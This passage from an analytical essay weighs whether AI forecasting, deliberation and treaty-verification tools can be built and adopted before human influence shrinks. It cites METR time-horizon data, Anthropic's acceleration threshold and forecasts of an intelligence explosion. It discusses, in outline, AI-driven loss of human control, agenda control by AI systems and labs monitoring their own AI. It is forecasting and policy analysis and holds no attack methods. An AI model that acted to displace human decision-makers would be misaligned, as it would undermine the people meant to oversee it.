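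## Whether the tools can be built and adopted in time

Finnveden's red-team test would take months, because nobody can score a forecast until its outcome is known. An early effort needs time for many steps like this one. It will succeed only if it brings useful tools sooner, people with power then use them, and human decisions still matter by that point.

### What special effort has gained so far

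Forecasting offers the clearest measurement of how much sooner specialist startups make good tools available, because general-purpose models show roughly what would have happened without the startups. Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen build software that leads a model like ChatGPT or Claude through a long research process. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, summer 2026) cites a Metaculus estimate that this software was worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. Another of his Astral Codex Ten posts, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts the lead at about six months. Without the startups, people with an ordinary chatbot would probably have had equally good forecasts six to nine months later.

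Forecasts have also become cheap. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how one read the question. The three might share a mistake, but an ordinary person can now afford a kind of forecast that only a few institutions used to buy. Metaculus has since released Autocast, a tool that forecasts almost any question a user asks. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania used it to estimate the chance of a war between the United States and China.

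Investors and customers paid for most of this, so the sceptics who expect the market to supply the tools are largely right about forecasting. An extra team with charitable funding would have gained only a fraction of those six to nine months. Companies have done less to test whether the tools work on policy questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, is preparing the test of conditional forecasts. FutureSearch added a feature for causal forecasts after Alexander sent the company a draft of the post. That speed-up cost almost nothing, but no study has shown that such features work.

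Deliberation tools have fewer paying customers than forecasting tools. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) describes projects that use AI to help democracy as "diverse, fragmented, and boutique", and finds that those led by policymakers or technology companies tend to have the most resources. Between mid-2025 and summer 2026, the best forecasting bots almost closed the gap with professional forecasters. Since 2024, no independent team appears to have even repeated that year's comparison between the Habermas Machine and human mediators. Money may not be the only reason deliberation tools have progressed more slowly. The builder of a forecasting bot can enter a public contest and get a score within weeks, whereas the builder of a deliberation tool has to recruit hundreds of people and then argue about what counts as success. An agreed test might therefore speed up the development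 of deliberation tools more than another prototype would.

Treaty verification has almost no customers until governments want a treaty, so special funding should make the most difference there. Alexander writes that the AI safety movement has recently put a lot of money and energy into a treaty of this kind. Nobody yet knows how much time this has saved. The main designs are still specifications and pilots. Installing taps in data centres also takes physical work and the owners' permission, and better AI models won't provide either.

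The Future of Life Foundation tried to get new tools built directly. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks, from July to October 2025, planning and prototyping tools for reasoning and coordination. Fellows got expert advice and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the end they could present their work to possible funders, including the foundation, which hoped some projects would become new organisations.

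The number of people outside the fellowship who still use each tool a year later would be a better measure of such a programme than its prototypes, which have become easy to make, as Jeffrey Liang's winning bot in the Metaculus Cup showed. The foundation could also follow the applicants it narrowly rejected to see how many built something similar anyway. Without published data of this kind, the fellowship is evidence that people will work on the tools if somebody pays them, but not that any tool reached its users sooner.

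### What six months is worth

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

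At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can handle grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months (2^(6/3.6)). When a tool is finished six months sooner, the models available can therefore handle tasks only about 31 per cent as long. If a tool became ready when models could handle 27-hour tasks, then six months earlier they could handle tasks of about 8.5 hours.

The answer depends on how fast the time horizon doubles. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 197 days over METR's whole record.

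| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Models' reach if the tool comes 3 months sooner | Models' reach if it comes 6 months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 56% | 31% |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 62% | 38% |
| METR, January 2026, whole record | 6.5 months | 72% | 53% |
| OpenAI's own research tasks, 2026 | Under 7 months | Under 74% | Under 55% |

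The last row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. In March they completed 23 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. These figures suggest that the length of task the agents can complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. This inference is rough, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents.

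These percentages depend only on the doubling time, which is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, which would put the 31 per cent figure between 28 and 35 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

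An AI that can complete tasks a third as long isn't necessarily a third as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer could score every task in METR's original set, no other agents interfered, and few tasks punished mistakes. Someone who wants to seize power has to deal with opponents, make irreversible choices and act without a clear measure of success.

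METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models do worse on some of those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

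Time horizon can also understate danger. A model could mislead a minister in a nine-minute conversation without being able to work alone for 27 hours, and a small gain in hacking skill could matter a great deal if it got an attacker past the last defence. Danger depends as well on who can use a model, what its owners want and how well others have prepared.

An early tool may also be weaker. A forecaster built on today's best model will be worse than one built on next year's, although the danger it has to guard against will be weaker too. Cable taps, laws that give inspectors access and officials' habit of writing down predictions don't have this problem. For tools that run on general models, the most useful early work is therefore probably on tests, permissions and users' trust, which developers can keep when they replace the model.

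### Why governments made little use of human forecasters

Governments have had access to good forecasts for years. In 2003 the Pentagon planned a market for trading on political events in the Middle East, but cancelled it almost as soon as senators condemned it as betting on terrorism. American intelligence agencies later ran a classified prediction market among their own staff for about a decade. They also paid for the tournament in which the Good Judgment Project identified its superforecasters. In 2020 the British government started an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. None of these seems to have become a routine part of how ministers make decisions.

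The time and effort required are part of the reason. An official who wants a superforecaster's opinion has to find one, agree on the exact wording of a question, wait for weeks, and then convince colleagues that the answer is worth taking seriously.

Even then, the official gets only a number. Telling the Future (2026), by the superforecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. A single probability is more useful to forecasting researchers than to someone who has to act. A minister who hears that a rival has a 30 per cent chance of approving a huge data centre still doesn't know the reasons for that estimate, what would change it, or what it implies for the available options.

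AI could help with both problems. A minister could ask an AI forecaster for its reasons, change an assumption and ask again, and compare twenty options in an afternoon. Alexander adds that people might accept AI forecasts more readily because science fiction has led them to expect precise probabilities from machines. He also suggests that "the Preseen AI" could earn a reputation that everyone recognises, whereas few people have heard of any particular superforecaster. Officials who rely on prediction markets also have to worry about traders who exploit loopholes in a question's wording, but an AI forecaster has no bet to win and so lacks that incentive.

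Finnveden's veil-of-ignorance argument is a reason to introduce an AI forecasting system before anyone knows whom it will contradict. A ministry could start with routine questions about budgets and delivery dates, so that the system has a track record before one of its forecasts threatens someone's policy.

Alexander is still pessimistic. Many policies survive although hardly any expert supports them, and adding AI as one more expert may not change that. Well-informed people also keep making false claims online that they could quickly correct by asking their own chatbot.

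FutureSearch's system put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1 per cent, and Preseen's at 2.2 per cent. Alexander had an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable, and kept supporting the treaty. That judgement may well be correct, given how badly forecasters have done on AI progress. A low probability also doesn't show that the work is pointless, because that depends on how much the work would raise it. But an official could dismiss almost any unwelcome forecast by saying that AI forecasters are unreliable on that question.

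Some policy experts reject the idea of AI forecasting more generally. In Atlantic Council's *AI and the future*, Emerson Brooking says that a policymaker who asked a language model what will happen next would be "very poorly served", and Tess deBlanc-Knowles argues that human decisions make world affairs too irregular to predict reliably. Both spoke about three years after ChatGPT's launch, before AI forecasters had caught up with the best human forecasters. The contests of 2026 have made their doubts about short-range questions outdated, but officials who still share those doubts won't use the tools, however accurate they have become.

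### Whether an AI forecast has changed a decision

Documented government use is scarce. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but doesn't say what the government asked or what it did with the answers. No public record appears to show a government making a different decision because of an AI forecast. Officials may have reasons to keep such cases secret, so the lack of public records is weak evidence that none exist.

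Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which compares probabilities from experts, the Metaculus crowd and the three startups, and includes the AI systems' reasons. It also adjusts the experts' forecasts for their tendency to be too pessimistic. This material could support a useful experiment, but the comparison doesn't measure whether anybody changed their mind after reading an AI forecast. It also isn't a clean test of accuracy, because the experts answered only six of the questions and could respond until 27 July, while Mantic's system had made its forecasts on 16 June.

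The group could use its next survey to test how experts respond to AI forecasts. Half of the experts, chosen at random, would see the AI forecasts and the reasons for them before giving their own, and the other half would see them afterwards. The researchers would then learn how much the AI forecasts changed the experts' forecasts and, once the outcomes are known, whether they made them more accurate. Repeating the test with civil servants, and asking them to recommend a policy as well as give a probability, would better show whether the AI forecasts improve policy decisions.

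The closest thing to a forecast with consequences comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had planned by that point to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely.

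The company made this forecast itself, and it also judges whether it has kept its promises. But the policy solves the minister's problem of what to do with a forecast, because somebody decided beforehand what the forecast would trigger. A health ministry could likewise promise to order vaccine supplies whenever a named forecaster put the risk of an epidemic above 10 per cent, which would make the forecast hard to ignore quietly.

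People adopt AI quickly when they see the benefit themselves. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. A researcher finds out within hours whether an agent's code works, and a hedge fund finds out within weeks whether a trade made money, but a foreign minister may never find out whether a forecast about a treaty was good advice. If this difference in feedback explains the difference in adoption, AI companies will keep getting faster while the governments that oversee them adopt the same technology slowly.

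### Signs that human influence is shrinking

To know how long humans will still hold influence, people need to measure that influence as well as AI's ability. Existing measures cover different institutions, and none covers human influence as a whole.

In the economy, the obvious sign that humans are losing influence would be a lasting fall in labour's share of output, which has long been about 60 per cent in the United States. Employment might fall sooner in the occupations that AI affects most, but according to Narayanan this hasn't happened to software engineers. Both signs could come late, because a firm could let AI systems choose its products, suppliers and prices for years while still paying its staff.

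Researchers often measure people's influence over the state using scores from V-Dem, a project that rates democracies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, these scores show that the average person in 2024 lived under no more democracy than in 1985, and that autocracies outnumbered democracies by 91 to 88, their first majority in twenty years. People have lost influence over many governments, but much of the decline came before capable AI, so AI can't be the main cause, though it could make the decline harder to reverse.

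Forecasts can give earlier warning than scores based on past events. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes an index built from forecasts on 153 questions about American democracy. One forecast puts the chance that a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026 at 3.5 per cent. The index rises when such probabilities rise, even if nobody has yet cancelled an election. It covers only one country, and a large group of partisans could try to distort it by joining Metaculus and submitting exaggerated forecasts.

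Neither measure would detect agenda control. If every legislator chose from options supplied by the same AI system, elections could remain free and the scores could stay high. Boudreaux's practical signs, such as how often officials override AI advice and how long they have to decide, would detect it better. Governments could collect those figures now, before anyone has a reason to hide them.

The most detailed figures on handing work to AI come from OpenAI. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, to 46 per cent. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research. These figures measure who does the work but not who makes the decisions. Researchers keep most of their influence if they choose the goals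 and understand the results, even if they delegate every task. If they approve whatever the AI suggests, they may have lost that influence even though they still do half the work.

### How quickly the window could close

The best evidence for a short window is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Their best guess is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attribute about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

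Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple series shows how this could happen. If the next big advance takes six months and each advance lets AI complete the following one in half the time, the advances take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 12 months in total, however many there are. If each advance took nine-tenths as long as the one before, the limit would be 60 months. If every advance took equally long, progress would continue at a constant pace.

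These numbers are invented for illustration, and limits on computing power or experiments would interrupt any such series. The two camps need to find out how much each improvement in AI shortens the wait for the next. Measuring one speed-up can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether another will follow.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of rapid AI progress, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills huge numbers of people or overthrows the government. People who fear such disasters more commonly think they are a few years away.

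People who expect a longer window put more weight on what AI does outside tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Public models complete half of METR's tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents complete slightly under half of real tasks at two to four hours. Naam also finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than fast forecasts imply. The higher threshold matters because a company can't leave its research to agents that fail half the time.

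Naam has a strong case that METR's chart overstates what AI can do today in ordinary work. His argument is weaker evidence that humans will still hold influence for decades, since OpenAI's figures imply that agents' reach more than doubled in seven months. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania suggests looking at market indicators instead. Investors have money at stake, but they care about profits, and a company can become very profitable while the public loses influence.

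Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because luck limits how accurate any forecaster can be and people are already close to that limit. So far AI has matched trained people, which is consistent with their prediction but also with steady improvement that will continue. Alexander expects a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two. If AI forecasters become much more accurate than people, one of the main reasons to expect slow change will look much weaker.

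The time available affects which tools are worth building now. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, a three-year experiment on how people forecast with AI help will finish too late, and only tools that already work and have users can matter much. About five years would leave time for trials in real committees and a working verification pilot. Verification is the hardest to schedule because it needs hardware, inspectors and the consent of rival governments. Those governments will want it most urgently if AI progress is fast.
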